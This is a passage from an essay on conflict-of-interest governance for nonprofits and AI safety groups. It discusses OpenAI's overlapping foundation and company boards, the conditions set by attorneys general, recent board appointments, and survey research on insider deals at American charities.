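An end date on a retained seat is easier to enforce, because nobody has to judge whether a conflict exists. But the board could re-elect the incubator's appointee as an ordinary director the next day. That may be a good choice if the person is useful, but the appointee shouldn't vote on it. The governing document should also stop the incubator's directors from voting to extend its right to the seat. Otherwise, two of them could renew it indefinitely with the vote of one grateful colleague.

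### Separate boards and outside approval

Robinson thought if EV had continued as a sponsor, it should have tried giving each project an advisory board. The board could have read its project's budget closely and objected when the host's interests differed from the project's. But the host's board could overrule or dissolve the advisory board, which would be more useful if it had a written right to see the accounts and contact the project's main funders directly.

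Requiring outside approval lets someone who isn't on either board stop a deal. In England and Wales, a charity generally needs an order from the Charity Commission or a court to sell land to one of its trustees. Few AI safety groups own land, so their outside approver is more likely to be a funder that makes its approval a condition of a grant.

Requiring approval only for deals above a threshold reduces the work of review, but the two sides can avoid it by splitting a contract. If deals over $25,000 need approval, five contracts of $20,000 each would escape review, so the rule should count everything paid to the related body in a year. The approver also needs a price from another supplier, because the charity and its former host may sincerely agree on a price that is too high.

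### OpenAI's overlapping boards

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 used nearly all of these tools. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose directors it appoints and can remove. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that nearly all the foundation's directors would sit on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance".

Two state attorneys general set limits on the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's foundation and company before agreeing not to object to the recapitalization. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two foundation directors must be off the company's board within a year. One of them must chair the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider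 only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This rule is meant to remove the conflict by giving directors the same duty on both boards.

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

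In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to its own board and the company's. This raised the share of foundation directors who also vote on the company's board from seven of eight to nine of ten. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, to its own board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, are the two foundation directors without a vote at the company, so the share is now nine of eleven.

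Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. OpenAI had said that a second foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the foundation's board, and California's text refers to a "current" director. Instead, the foundation added a new person, and nobody gave up a seat at the company. The deadline still did some good, since without it the foundation might have had only one director who served solely on its board.

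When most of a board has a conflict, Delaware law allows a committee of as few as two directors to approve a deal, so Kolter and Christiano are enough to form one. But the foundation doesn't have to send them every dispute with the company. For example, the company must give the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the California Attorney General's agreement lets the foundation's board decide. Nine of the board's eleven members also owe duties to the company, which would bear the cost.

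The safety committee has a similar problem. In late 2025, three of its four members were also voting members of the company's board. If those three are still on the committee, Christiano's arrival makes them three of five. They probably wouldn't recuse themselves from a decision to halt a release, because their legal duty on safety is the same in both roles. But they would also know how much the delay would cost the company, and they might have approved the budget that assumed the release.

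*OpenAI Report Card* also lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have a financial interest. The largest is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the California agreement. The critics say that two directors, Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, held shares in Cerebras. Whether that makes the contract improper depends on who approved it, what they knew and whether the price was fair. Adding directors who serve only on the foundation's board doesn't answer those questions.

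Christiano's appointment also shows how recusal can hurt another organization. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on evaluating advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is the right precaution, but it removes an unusually qualified person from the government's evaluation work.

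### Evidence from American charities

Ostrower (2007) surveyed thousands of charities about their boards for *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Insider Deals and Other Controversial Board Practices Persist, Study Finds* reports that 21% had bought goods, services or property from companies affiliated with their directors. Yet 71% didn't require directors to disclose financial interests in the charity's suppliers.

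*Insider Deals Are Common Among Nonprofit Boards, Study Finds* (Panepento and Fain, 2007) reports that almost half of large nonprofits had made deals with directors. A third of the deals went ahead without prior approval from the other directors, so even a good recusal rule would not have applied to them. Some of these deals were probably favors to the charity, such as a director's firm doing legal work at a discount.

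The survey may make boards look better than they were because charities chose whether to respond and described their own practices. Ostrower warned of this bias, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (2007), the nonprofit finance expert Dan Prives objects that nearly 85% of the 5,115 charities spent less than $2 million a year. That is a fair criticism of the averages, but many young AI safety groups are about that size. The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The survey took place in 2005, before Form 990 included a question about conflict policies, and more charities probably have one now.

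A written policy may not change what directors do, so it helps to look at losses. *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) studied 1,528 American charities from 2008 to 2012. It compared eleven measures of governance with whether a charity had reported a significant "asset diversion", meaning theft or unauthorized use of its assets. The measures covered the board's monitoring, the independence of key people, the example set by leaders, and oversight by those who provide the money. Better governance in all four areas was associated with a lower chance of a diversion.

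This association may not be causal, because careful people may both write good rules and hire honest staff. The measure of loss is also imperfect, because charities report only the diversions they discover. Well-run charities are likely to discover a larger share of them, so Harris and colleagues may have underestimated how much good governance helps.

Their results are most relevant to failures like those at the sponsors that lost their projects' money. They are less relevant to a spinout that pays its former host too much under a board-approved contract, because an authorized payment generally isn't a diversion, even if half the directors who voted for it worked for the host.
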